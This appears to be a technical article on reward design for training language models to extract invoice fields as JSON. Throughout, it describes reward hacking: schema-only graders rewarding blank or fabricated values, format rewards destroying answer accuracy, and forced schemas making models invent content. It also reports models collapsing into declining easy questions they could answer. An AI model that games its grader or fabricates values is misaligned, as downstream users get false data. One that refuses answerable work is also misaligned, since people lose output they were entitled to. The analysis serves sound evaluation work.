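Here *p* is an outcome's current probability and *a* is its reward minus the average reward. If two outcomes have the same positive *a*, the more likely one becomes even more likely relative to the other.

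On an easy invoice, the model might return the correct object 60% of the time, an empty form 10% of the time and broken JSON the rest. If valid output scores 1 and broken output scores 0, the average score is 0.7, so *a* is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for both valid answers. The right-hand side is then 0.18 − 0.03 = 0.15, and the correct object pulls further ahead of the empty form. On a hard invoice, where the model returns an empty form 60% of the time and the correct object 10% of the time, the empty form pulls further ahead of the correct object at the same rate.

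Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto a few outcomes is unavoidable, even when rewards are equal. Their equation implies a weaker result for a schema-only grader. Once no broken outputs remain, every *a* is zero and the drift stops, whatever mix of correct and empty answers is left.

Many training setups also include a penalty for drifting from the starting model, known as the KL penalty. It measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their original values. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses its effect for rewards of 0 or 1. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result gives each output *y* a probability proportional to

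*a*(*y*) · e^(*v*(*y*)/β)

where *a*(*y*) now stands for the starting model's probability and *v*(*y*) for the reward. Two valid outputs have the same *v*, so they get the same multiplier, and the ratio between them stays exactly as it was.

On the easy invoice, an ideal run with a very small β would remove the broken outputs, raising the correct object's share from 60% to 86% and leaving the empty form at 14%, even though the grader doesn't check values. On the hard invoice, the shares are reversed, so empty forms would rise from 60% to 86%. In both cases, the penalty preserves the starting model's ratio of correct objects to empty forms.

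Real training may not reach this ideal. Dymetman points out that a model may be unable to represent the exact mix of valid outputs but can easily concentrate on a few of them. In his toy example, a model writes sequences of three symbols, and the nine sequences whose first and last symbols match are valid, out of 27 possible. With β at 0.2, the model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol. With β at 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. These sequences were easy to write by copying the previous symbol. A fixed invoice object is similarly easy, since the model can write it without reading the invoice, but we can't infer from such a small example how often a large model would end up doing so.

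Liu and colleagues omit the KL penalty. They argue that its purpose is to keep a model within the range where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based check stays accurate however far the model drifts. This makes sense for mathematics, where the rule compares the model's answer with the right one. A schema-only grader is also rule-based, but it is accurate only about the schema. It doesn't check the values, so dropping the penalty removes the only part of the training objective that can treat a correct vendor differently from an empty one.

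## What have experiments shown about valid structure and correct values?

Even without fine-tuning for extraction, models often return valid JSON with wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a passage, a question and a JSON schema, then compared the values in each answer with gold values. The passages came from Wikipedia (5,000 records), PDF pages (209) and recorded meetings (115). Every model received the pages and meetings as text transcripts, so the scores don't depend on how well a model processes images or audio.

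The main measure counts leaves, the single values at the ends of a JSON object's branches. The scoring program lists each leaf of the gold object with its path, such as `items.0.name` for the name of the first item, and looks up the same path in the model's output. A leaf is correct only if the two values are identical. If the output doesn't parse or breaks the schema, all its leaves score 0. The Acme invoice has four leaves. The object with four correct values but a string for the amount would score 0 on this measure, while the tutorial's grader would give it half marks.

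The table shows the model with the most correct leaves for each source.

| Source | Best model | Outputs that fit the schema | Correct leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| Images | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% |

With the three sources combined, 19 of the 21 models produced output that fit the schema more than 93% of the time. These combined rates mostly reflect the text records, which far outnumber the others. On images, validity ranged from 75% to nearly 100%, and on audio from 54% to 99%.

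Invalid outputs explain little of the gap between schema validity and value accuracy. GLM-4.7 gets only about 85% of leaf values right in the outputs that fit the schema, a figure we get by dividing its overall leaf accuracy of 83.0% by its validity rate. On audio, Qwen3-30B fit the schema 99.1% of the time but got only 19.7% of leaf values right. On text, GPT-5.4 almost never broke the schema, but fewer than half of its objects had every value correct.

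Singh and colleagues ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and stronger models have come out since. So the exact percentages are a poor guide to what a customer would see in late 2026.

### What exact match counts as wrong

Exact match is harsh. A model got no credit for a leaf if it wrote "United States" where the gold value was "American", or if it changed "December 1st" to "First of December". Lists must match the gold order, even where order doesn't matter.

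Other mismatches were real errors. One meeting transcript gave a product's target market as 15 to 35 years, but a model wrote "25 to 35". That string would pass a schema check, and a person skimming the output would have no reason to doubt it.

Singh and colleagues also report a softer score, which gives partial credit for shared words. It raises GLM-4.7's result on text from 83.0% to 88.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's on audio from 23.7% to 46.4%. But the softer score is sometimes too generous. For example, "25 to 35" earns 0.57 because it shares two words with "15 to 35 years". The share of usable values is probably between the strict and softer scores.

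I think the audio result is the least useful guide to invoices, because many of its questions are about things like decisions and action items, which two careful people would word differently. Their wording would vary much less for a vendor, date, amount or currency.

### Typed forms and short emails

On clean, typed documents, models can get field values right almost as often as they produce valid structure. *VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models extract values from 1,777 US government forms, which software had filled with invented names, dates and amounts. Because the software wrote the values, the researchers knew nearly all the right answers without reading the forms. Given images of the forms, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.0% of fields right, and Qwen3-VL 8B, an open model small enough to run on one GPU, got 96.6%.

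Amounts of money separated the models more than most fields did. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97% of them right and InternVL3.5 2B got 82%.

A typed invoice is more like these forms than like a meeting transcript, so a strong model may get most of the values right before training. Training it with a schema-only grader would then have little to improve, and could only preserve those correct values or damage them.

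In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) tested 22 open-weight models and GPT-4o on 995 synthetic emails, such as sick-leave requests and support tickets. Each email contained all the information the schema required. The best two models, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, got about 52% of the JSON objects entirely right.

That figure can be low even when most fields are right, because one wrong field makes the whole object count as wrong. If an object has seven fields and a model gets each one right 91% of the time, independently of the others, about 52% of its objects will be entirely correct. Still, the share of entirely correct objects may be what matters most to a company that pays invoices automatically.

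### What happens to values when software enforces the schema

Constrained decoding changes output structure without any training, so it tests fairly directly whether better structure brings better values. Singh and colleagues tried it with three models on the audio records. The last column below divides correct leaves by valid outputs to separate the effect on values from the effect on structure.

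| Model | Valid outputs | Correct leaves | Correct leaves within valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

The two Gemini models gained a few points of value accuracy, but almost entirely because fewer outputs scored an automatic 0. Within the valid outputs, the values were about as accurate as before. (GPT-5.4 became less valid under enforcement, which is odd, and the researchers don't explain it.)

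Tenckhoff and colleagues ran a larger version of this comparison. They gave models a prompt containing the schema and an example, with and without software that enforced the schema. Across all models, enforcement cut failed outputs from 1,597 to 18, but perfect objects also fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646. Missing keys and values became rarer, while wrong values and extra keys became more common.

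The tradeoff is clearest in DeepSeek-R1 14B. Under enforcement, its perfect objects fell from 433 to 364, and every faulty object contained a wrong value.

A third test comes from *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an Apple benchmark in which models extract JSON from images. *SO-Bench* compared ordinary prompting with OpenAI's and Google's structured-output settings on about 1,200 of its examples. With those settings, the share of matching fields fell for all six models, by 1.7 to 5.1 points. Four of the models also produced fewer valid outputs, so something other than the constraint may have gone wrong there. But GPT-4o mini's validity rose from 95.2% to 99.8% while its field match fell from 56.9% to 51.9%.

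None of these experiments involves a reward, so they can't show drift during training. But they are evidence against the idea that field values will improve on their own once the structure is right.

### Small models that misplace values or leave them out

Below about 4 billion parameters, structure becomes a serious problem. Barzelay and colleagues found that some small models repeat the schema in their answer, a failure they call schema echo. Qwen3-VL 2B often reads the form correctly and then wraps the values in pieces of the schema. On the invoice task, that would look like this:

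```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "vendor": "Acme Corp",
    "date": "2024-03-15",
    "amount": 1250.00,
    "currency": "USD"
  }
}
```

InternVL3.5 1B more often copies out the schema with no values. Schema echo lowers the affected models' scores by 45 to 65 points. Qwen3-VL 2B got 34.2% of all fields right, but 91.5% of those on the forms where it used the requested structure.

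The failure was triggered by `$defs`, a keyword for reusable definitions that Pydantic writes by default when it exports nested classes. When the researchers edited the prompt to put each definition directly where it was used, Qwen3-VL 2B's score on the affected forms rose from 27.4% to 91.8%, a larger gain than most training runs achieve. The invoice schema is flat, so it wouldn't trigger this failure.

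The two h2oVL Mississippi models received a template with empty values to fill in. They never echoed a schema, but the 800-million-parameter version left 52% of the fields empty and the 2-billion-parameter version left 27% empty. Both did better on the first quarter of a form's fields than on the last, by a factor of 2.1 for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger.

The tutorial's grader would give 0.5 to the wrapped invoice, so training would push the model towards the right structure, and the values would become usable. It would give 1.0 to a form with half its strings empty, so training would either not correct the empty strings or reinforce them.

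Fine-tuning can improve the field values as well as the structure. NuExtract 2.0, a 2B model that its developers fine-tuned for extraction, got 90.8% of fields right, while its base model got 9.7%. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, since NuExtract used its own published format and the base model got the benchmark's general one. Even so, the result shows that a model of this size can learn to return correct values in the right structure.

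### Rewards for structure alone

The invoice tutorial is the clearest case of a reward based only on the schema in an extraction task. Daily Dose of Data Science tested the model on 50 held-out prompts before and after training. The number of outputs that fit the schema rose from 31 (62%) to 41 (82%). GPT-4.1 scored 58% on the same test.

The tutorial does not report how many field values were correct. The result would be 82% whether the 41 valid outputs were all correct or all blank. Measuring value accuracy would have required someone to label 200 values.

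It is also unclear what the model learned about structure. The two sample prompts ask for "the following fields" but never list them. If the other prompts are like that, a model has to guess that the grader checks for `vendor` and not `supplier`, and training may mostly have taught it four key names. That would make the comparison with GPT-4.1 unfair, and a longer prompt might have achieved the same result without training. But 62% would be surprisingly high for guesswork, so the real prompts may have contained more information.

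A small experiment on school mathematics measured whether the answers were correct, though the task didn't use JSON. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had to solve word problems step by step and put its final answer between a pair of tags. The experimenter trained it on 100 problems with three different rewards and counted an answer as accurate if the last number in the output was correct.

| Reward | Outputs with the tags | Accurate answers |
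|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 43.8% → 100% | 22.8% → 2.5% |
| Correct answer only | 39.0% → 6.2% | 25.8% → 33.5% |
| Both, with 70% of the weight on the answer | 39.0% → 83.8% | 25.8% → 32.5% |

With the tags-only reward, accuracy had fallen to 6.0% after only 20 of the 100 training steps, although 96.7% of outputs had the tags.

One guess is that the model tended to skip its working when it used the tags, so rewarding the tags also trained it to skip the working. The same kind of correlation can make field values drift, but mathematics is probably more fragile than extraction in this respect, because a model can copy "Acme Corp" without any working. The experiment also used one very small model and a single random seed. It shows that a format-only reward can destroy a skill the model already had, but not how often that happens with invoices.

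The third row is just as useful to a customer. With both rewards, the model learned most of the format and kept almost all of the gain in accuracy.

### Rewards that mix structure with content

Lu and colleagues trained for valid structure using a method they call Schema Reinforcement Learning. Part of the reward comes from a validator that measures the share of the output's tokens that are correct, so a nearly valid object gets a higher reward than a badly malformed one. The rest comes from a learned reward model, which they update during training. They trained on about 37,000 schemas and tested on their own benchmark, SchemaBench.

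| LLaMA-3.1 8B | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SchemaBench schema tasks | 36.45 | 60.59 | 79.67 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.91 | 89.46 | 90.90 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 85.60 | 63.80 | 88.00 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.83 | 66.97 | 70.74 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 84.98 | 84.56 | 84.81 |

The schema score more than doubled. The other four tests also require JSON but grade the answer inside it, and their scores changed only slightly; some rose and others fell. The MATH500 results may be unreliable, because the same table gives GPT-4o only 41.40 on that test. If the reported scores are accurate, reinforcement learning harmed the answers less than supervised fine-tuning did.

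These results are limited evidence about extraction, because in most of the schema tasks the model gets a schema and invents an object that fits it. It has no source document, such as an invoice, that would make one vendor name correct, so plausible filler is what the task calls for.

One of the tasks is close to extraction. The model has to copy a given string full of backslashes and quotation marks into a particular field, and the validator checks that the string arrived intact. LLaMA-3.1 8B's score on this task rose from 12.02 to 69.86. That kind of improvement would help with a supplier name such as Miller "Mill" Tools, but it came from a check on the value.

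Better structure also seems to have helped with tool calls, which need the right function and arguments. On the live part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the 8B model answering in JSON scored 24.08 before training and 70.10 after. Much of the gain came from fixing a formatting failure, since the untrained model scored 53.62 in its usual tool-calling format. The remaining 16 points are the best evidence in these studies that training on structure can carry over to content. But with the smaller LLaMA-3.2 3B, supervised fine-tuning scored higher than training on structure, 64.10 to 57.00.

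#### A reward that pays nothing for blanks

Feng and colleagues used a reward that depends on the values from the start. Invalid JSON gets −0.1. Any other output gets the share of fields that match the gold object, squared, and the reward is cut by a fifth if the output breaks the schema. Here is how that would work for the Acme invoice, with the string amount counted as a mismatch:

| Output | Tutorial's grader | SO-Bench reward |
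|---|---|---|
| The correct object | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fits the schema, two of four fields right | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Correct values, but the amount as a string | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Three empty strings and an amount of 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Not JSON | 0 | −0.1 |

The researchers trained an internal 3B model on 14,000 examples with this reward. For comparison, they also trained it on the same examples with supervised fine-tuning.

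| Model | Fits the schema | Matching fields | Entire object matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.7% | 45.6% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 72.0% | 47.1% | 4.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 54.9% | 6.5% |

Structure improved by 13.3 points and field values by only 1.5, even though the grader gave no credit for a blank form. This weakens the case for blaming the grader when value accuracy stays flat. Structure may be easier for a model to learn than reading. Feng and colleagues suspect that their 3B model had reached its limit and couldn't learn much more from its own attempts, whereas the supervised examples contained answers from much stronger models.

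The experiment didn't include a second model trained on schema validity alone, so we can't tell how much the reward for correct values contributed. It may have produced the 1.5-point gain or prevented a fall.

#### A mostly structural reward with unreliable figures

Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, trained Qwen3-4B to write recipes as JSON objects with ingredients, steps and nutritional information. Their reward gives:

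- 1.0 if the JSON parses
- 1.0 if all the required keys appear
- up to 0.4 for putting the output in a labelled code block
- up to 0.5 for overlap with the words of a reference recipe

A penalty of 0.01 applies if the length is outside a set range. The maximum is 2.9, and an output with the right keys but no useful content can get about 2.4, or 83%.

A model trained to generate recipes with a reward based mostly on structure reached 89.7% structural accuracy, compared with 65.4% for the same model after supervised fine-tuning. Its content accuracy, a blend of word overlap and ratings from GPT-4 Turbo, was also higher, at 84.5% compared with 80.0%.

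The word-overlap term was active throughout Hu and Wu's experiments and may have protected the field values. They removed the parsing, key and code-block terms one at a time but never removed the word-overlap term, so they didn't test what happens without it. When they examined the trained model's failures by hand, most were valid JSON with incorrect values. Their 1.5% "hallucination rate" doesn't include these failures because it counts invented keys.

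The paper also shows signs of carelessness. One chart gives the maximum reward as 3.2. The zero-shot score on a mathematics task is 25.5% in the text and 15.2% in the table. The paper describes a PPO baseline trained with LoRA, a low-compute fine-tuning method, but later lists the absence of such a baseline as a limitation. It also misnames GRPO as "Gradient Regularized Policy Optimization". The general pattern may still be right, but a customer shouldn't choose reward weights based on these numbers.

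### The case for rewarding structure

Structural rewards address a real problem, because correct values are of little use to a program that can't read the JSON containing them. In SO-Bench, Qwen3-VL 2B fit the schema on only 16% of images, and the 32B version did so on 48%. Lu and colleagues found that 23% of LLaMA-3.2 3B's outputs and 36% of MiniCPM-3 4B's didn't parse.

Structure arguably has to come first, because a grader that compares fields can't give much credit until it can find them. In the recipe run, the parsing reward rose quickly over the first 100 steps, and the content reward climbed more slowly over the next 150. Hu and Wu describe this as a curriculum that emerged on its own, although they had deliberately given structure more weight.

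Partial credit for structure also seems to help. In a test by Lu and colleagues, training LLaMA-3.2 3B with a pass-or-fail check raised its schema score from 28.51 to 31.15, while the same amount of training with a finer validator that gave partial credit raised it to 35.59. This supports the tutorial's use of half marks.

These are good reasons to include structure in a reward, but weaker reasons to leave out value checks. The second phase in the recipe run could happen only because the reward included a content term that could still improve, and the invoice grader has no such term. A customer can also get better structure without giving up value checks. The SO-Bench reward raised validity even though it scored only matching fields, and the mathematics model learned its tags while also being rewarded for correct answers.

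The argument is also much weaker for large models. Most of the frontier models in these tests fit the schema well over 90% of the time before any training, and constrained decoding can often handle the rest. But constrained decoding may be slower. Hu and Wu measured about 15 tokens per second with it and 91 without, which could matter to a company that runs a small model on its own hardware.

### Has anyone counted the blanks?

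The results described here don't include how often a purely schema-based reward led to empty or placeholder values. Only the invoice run used such a reward for extraction, and its results include only a count of valid outputs.

The closest measurements come from other settings. The h2oVL models left many fields empty, but a schema-only reward did not cause this. Tuccio and colleagues saw blanks increase under one of their rewards, but that reward measured the output's probability, not its fit to a schema. The mathematics experiment used a format-only reward and measured accuracy, but its outputs had no fields to leave blank.

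A short script could supply the missing count of empty strings, zeros and "N/A"s in the tutorial's 50 test outputs before and after training, without anyone having to label an invoice. Counting invented vendors and dates would take more work, because someone would have to compare each output with the invoice text.

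## When should an empty field earn credit?

Some invoices have no date. If the Acme bill read "Bill from Acme Corp, total $1,250.00 USD", the correct date would be `null`, which means "no value" in JSON. The tightened schema shown earlier accepts only a string in the date field, so an object with a null date scores 0.5 and one with an invented date scores 1.0. The rule was meant to stop the model from leaving fields blank, but it also trains the model to invent dates when the invoice has none.

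The customer has to allow blanks and then decide what a blank is worth, which depends on whether the document contains the value.

### Right and wrong blanks

| Output for the date field | The invoice has a date | The invoice has no date |
|---|---|---|
| The correct date | Correct value | Can't happen |
| Any other date | Wrong value | Fabrication |
| `null` | Omission | Correct blank |
| No `date` key | Omission, and broken structure if the schema requires the key | Correct blank, with the same structural problem |

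*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) separates omission from fabrication because omission loses true information, while fabrication can feed false information to other systems. A clerk can see a blank date and look it up, but has no reason to check an invented one. According to an unrelated benchmark also named *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), the typical failure on dense forms is inventing a value for a blank field. Very small models can make the opposite error and leave fields blank, as the h2oVL models did.

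The grader should also convert placeholders such as "" and "N/A" to null before comparing values. Otherwise, a model that writes "N/A" for the date on an undated invoice gets the same mark as one that invents a date. Zeros need more care because they can be real values. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026) uses military press releases as its example, and in three of its four sample records the correct minimum number of people killed is 0.

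### How comparing values can still reward blanks

Suppose the customer adds a field for the purchase-order number, which 80% of its invoices don't have. The grader now compares each value with the gold value and gives 1 for a match, including when both are null. A model that always writes null earns an average of 0.8 on this field without reading the invoices.

The same thing happens across a long form, such as one with ten fields, three of which have values in the document. The table compares the share of matching fields with three measures that ignore correct blanks. Precision is the share of the model's values that are right, recall is the share of the document's values that the model found, and F1 combines the two.

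| Output | Matching fields | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten fields blank | 0.7 | Undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Three right values, seven blanks | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two right values, eight blanks | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Three right values, four invented, three blanks | 0.6 | 0.43 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Three right values, seven invented | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.46 |

The empty form scores 0.7 but has a recall and an F1 of zero. It also scores higher than an output that found all three values but invented four others. If those two outputs are in the same GRPO group, training favours the empty one. A company worried about false data might accept that ranking, but it probably wouldn't think the empty form deserves 0.7.

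Some ways of computing F1 have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues give credit for correct nulls in their F1, so the empty form would score 0.7 there too.

The scoring function in *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* treats a missing key the same as a null value. It looks up each field with Python's `get`, which returns `None` when the key is missing, and JSON's null also becomes `None` in Python. An output of `{}` would therefore earn 0.7 on the ten-field form.

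OpenAI warns customers about skewed datasets, in which one label appears most of the time and the model learns to guess it. For the purchase-order number, that label is null. OpenAI advises balancing the data or giving rare cases more weight. If the customer includes four copies of each invoice that has a purchase-order number, half the rows will have one, and a model that always writes null will earn 0.5.

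Multiplying the scores on those rows by four wouldn't work under GRPO, because all the outputs in a group share the multiplier and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Repeating the rows works, but it also makes purchase-order numbers look more common than they are, which could lead the model to make one up when it can't tell whether an invoice has one.

### When a guess pays

Now take a field that certainly has a value, such as the total on a badly scanned invoice. The model can write its best guess or leave the field blank. Suppose the grader gives 1 for the right value, *b* for a blank and −*c* for a wrong value, and the guess has probability *p* of being right. The guess earns on average

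*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

and the blank earns *b*. The guess is better when *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > *b*, which rearranges to

*p* > (*b* + *c*)/(1 + *c*)

| Blank earns (*b*) | Wrong value costs (*c*) | A guess pays when its chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Above 0%, so always |
| 0.3 | 0 | Above 30% |
| 0 | 1 | Above 50% |
| 0 | 4 | Above 80% |
| 0 | 9 | Above 90% |

The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that declining to answer is never the best response under such grading, and finds that most popular benchmarks use it. It proposes setting a threshold of *t* with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer and no credit for a blank. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) picks the 80% row for company knowledge-base assistants. The 50% row is common in research on training models to decline, and *TIAR* (2026) criticises it for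 applying the same threshold however hard the questions are.

#### Setting the threshold from costs

A customer can use the cost of mistakes to calculate how confident a model should be before it fills in a field. Suppose a blank date costs $2 of a clerk's time, and a wrong date costs $40 on average in late fees and corrections. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, it costs 40(1 − *p*) dollars on average, which is less than $2 only if *p* is above 95%. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a blank to the cost of a wrong value. If a blank currency field also costs $2 but a wrong currency costs only $5 because someone always catches it, the threshold for that field is 60%.

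For the date, the customer can get a 95% threshold by setting either *b* = 0 and *c* = 19, or *b* = 0.95 and *c* = 0. GRPO would treat the two settings identically if the customer used the same one for every field, because adding 19 to each score under the first and dividing by 20 gives the score under the second. The second setting is easier to use because OpenAI's graders score from 0 to 1.

If output that doesn't parse still gets 0, penalties can also make broken JSON score higher than an honest attempt. With *b* = 0 and *c* = 1, for example, an invoice with one right value and three wrong ones averages −0.5. The score for broken output has to be at or below the worst score for valid output.

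#### Fields that may be absent

For the purchase-order number, the model also has to judge whether the invoice has one at all. Let *q* be the chance that it does, and let a correct blank earn 1. A blank then earns 1 − *q* + *qb* on average, so a guess pays when

*p* > (1 − *q* + *qb* + *c*)/(1 + *c*)

When *b* and *c* are both 0, the threshold is 1 − *q*. On a clean invoice with a visible purchase-order number, *q* is close to 1 and writing the number is clearly better. On an illegible scan, the model may know only the general rate, so *q* is 0.2. A guess would then need an 80% chance of being right, but its chance can't exceed the 20% chance that the number exists. The skew in the data therefore matters most on documents that the model reads poorly.

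### Training may miss the threshold

The formula describes a model that has an accurate estimate of its chance of being right and maximises its score. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026) uses an equivalent scoring rule and notes that the rule gives the model an incentive but not that estimate.

Training can also make models decline more often than the reward justifies. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes separate training runs that gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a value between −1 and 0 for declining. When declining scored −1, the same as a wrong answer, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, the formula puts the threshold at 5%, so a model should still have answered almost every question it had any idea about. Instead, the share of questions answered dropped abruptly. Raising the reward for declining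 further made little difference.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard general-knowledge questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering on a test set of 500 easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. But when the researchers forced the model to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time.

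They argue that the model learned to decline from the hard questions, and that this behavior spread to the easy ones because the same internal signal controlled both. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. Once a model declines almost everything, it rarely samples an answer, so it has little chance to learn that answering can earn reward. The KL penalty doesn't correct this, because its effect on the decision to answer weakens at the same time. *KARL* (2026) also reports a collapse into declining under the 1, 0 and −1 scheme, after which all the outputs in a group score the same and learning stops.

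GRPO can also change the threshold the customer chose. Suppose three of four outputs leave the date blank and one gives a date, with *b* = 0. The date's advantage is +1.73 if it is right and −1.73 if it is wrong, whether the penalty *c* is 1 or 9, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows with the penalty. Training then favours dates that are right more than half the time, even if the customer wanted 90%. Che and colleagues show that this happens whenever answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one. An invoice's score combines several fields, so the penalty would cancel less exactly.

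Che and colleagues' remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and learn to estimate its confidence, then let software discard the doubtful answers. On invoices, the model would give a date and a confidence score, and the customer's program would blank the date if the score was below 95%. The customer could then change the threshold without retraining the model. But Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal state, which customers of a hosted service usually can't do, and they didn't test confidence scores that the model writes in its output.

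In these experiments, models answered questions from memory. A model reading an invoice has the evidence in front of it, so it may be able to tell more easily when a value is missing. Still, a customer who adds credit for blanks should expect the share of blanks to jump rather than change smoothly with the amount of credit.

### Schemas that force an answer

Giving credit for empty fields helps only if the schema allows them. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide says that strict schemas must list every field as required, so a field that may be empty has to allow null. The guide also warns that the model always tries to fit the schema and can hallucinate when the input is unrelated to it. It suggests telling the model to return empty values in that case.

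One example in the guide declares a temperature unit as a string or null but lists only "F" and "C" under `enum`. A grader built on jsonschema would therefore mark down a null output even when null is correct. Adding null to the `enum` list fixes this.

In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a customer describes giving GPT-5.2 an invoice schema and no invoice. The model returned a filled-in object, although the prompt told it to leave fields at their defaults. Another user noticed that the invoice date was in 1970, a common default in computing, and suggested allowing a second output structure for "insufficient information". The customer couldn't reproduce the problem when calling the model directly through the API, so the cause is unclear.

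#### With and without a way out

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) measured how much the output format affects invented answers. He showed 13 models social media posts with counts of likes and replies, but not the replies themselves, then asked how people were reacting. The models answered in prose, in JSON that allowed null or "insufficient evidence", or in JSON that required an answer in every field. The table gives the share of outputs with invented reactions for six of the models.

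| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON with required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect most clearly, since it rarely invented anything until the schema required it. Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. That is less convincing for the open-weight models, because eight of the nine already invented reactions at least 82% of the time when answering in prose.

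Claude Haiku 4.5 got its 0% by ignoring the schema and explaining in prose why it couldn't fill in the form. The tutorial's grader would score that explanation 0 and an invented answer 1, so training would remove the honest response.

The type of field matters too. In a second test, Usman gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. It invented the customer's mood, which it had to pick from a fixed list, in all 20 trials. It never invented the customer's words, because it could write "no quote available" in a free-text field. Likewise, if a fixed list of currencies has no null option, the model has to pick one even when the invoice names no currency.

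#### Lists with a minimum length

A schema can also force a model to invent items by setting a minimum list length. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, tested eight open-weight models on real emails, receipts, job advertisements and other documents. The correct list was empty for 105 of the documents. For those documents, the models listed at least one item in 34.9% of outputs when the schema set no minimum, and in 82.4% when software enforced a minimum of one. Allowing "N/A" as an item lowered that rate to 30.0%.

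The "N/A" option worked much better in Barali and Paudel's tests than for most of Usman's open-weight models. Barali and Paudel's prompt told the models when to use "N/A", and their set included larger models. They also asked for facts in a document, while Usman asked about the mood of a crowd, a question that may encourage guessing. When they required at least three or five items from documents that contained fewer, "N/A" reduced the share of padded lists only from 90.1% to 51.0%. The two smallest models hardly used it.

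Most of the padding was real text from the document that didn't belong in the field, such as "Thanks, Alan" in a list of an email's requests. If a schema required three line items from the Acme invoice, a model might list the vendor's name as one of them.

Telling models that they may return fewer items can make them miss more real ones. When the schema showed a minimum without enforcing it, adding a line that said a shorter list was fine stopped the extra padding on average. But the models then missed 24.3% of the real items, compared with 17.0% when the schema set no minimum. Sending a short list back with the validation error, as some software libraries do automatically, was worse than doing nothing. Among the lists from Qwen3.5-9B that Barali and Paudel sent back, the share with too many items rose from 10.0% to 69.0%.

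### Disguised missing values

People also fill in required fields with whatever the form accepts. In 2006, Ronald Pearson described the resulting problem as disguised missing data, entries that look like values but stand for "unknown". Hua and Pei (2007) give the example of customers filling in web forms and note that such entries are hard to find when they fall within the normal range.

In 2018, Qahtan, Elmagarmid and colleagues, in *FAHES*, checked 100 tables by hand, mostly from public sources, and found disguised missing values in more than half. Among their examples are:

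- a blood pressure of 0
- an ID of −1
- the phone number 11111111
- the event date 20010101
- "Some college" as a person's education

Language models can produce the same kinds of entry, sometimes because the prompt tells them to. One prompt that Feng and colleagues used in SO-Bench tells the model that when it can't find a required value, it should fill a string field with "#", repeated to reach any minimum length, and choose the first option if the field has a fixed list. Given an unreadable invoice and the tightened schema, a model following this prompt would enter "##" as the vendor and "USD" as the currency. The "##" is easy to spot, but the "USD" looks the same as it would for any other dollar invoice.

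FAHES, the detector that Qahtan and colleagues built, looks for such entries in three ways. It flags values whose layout differs from the rest of the column, along with repeated or sequential characters such as 5555555555. It flags numbers far from the others, such as an age of 1000. It also flags ordinary values that occur unusually often and are scattered at random through the table. If "2024-01-01" appears on 140 of 1,000 invoices, it is probably filler if the suppliers have nothing else in common, but probably real if all 140 come from one landlord who bills every January.

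A grader that scores one output at a time can't measure these frequencies, so the customer has to examine a batch of outputs together, and do the same with the gold values before training. If a clerk typed 2001-01-01 for every unknown date, a grader that compares values will reward the model for writing 2001-01-01 and mark a correct null as an omission.

Frequency checks detect filler only if it repeats. Qahtan and colleagues exclude carefully faked values and focus on common ones, since rare ones have little effect on statistics. If a model invents a different believable date for each invoice, no date repeats often enough for a frequency check to detect.

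## How do copied text and plausible filler pass checks on values?

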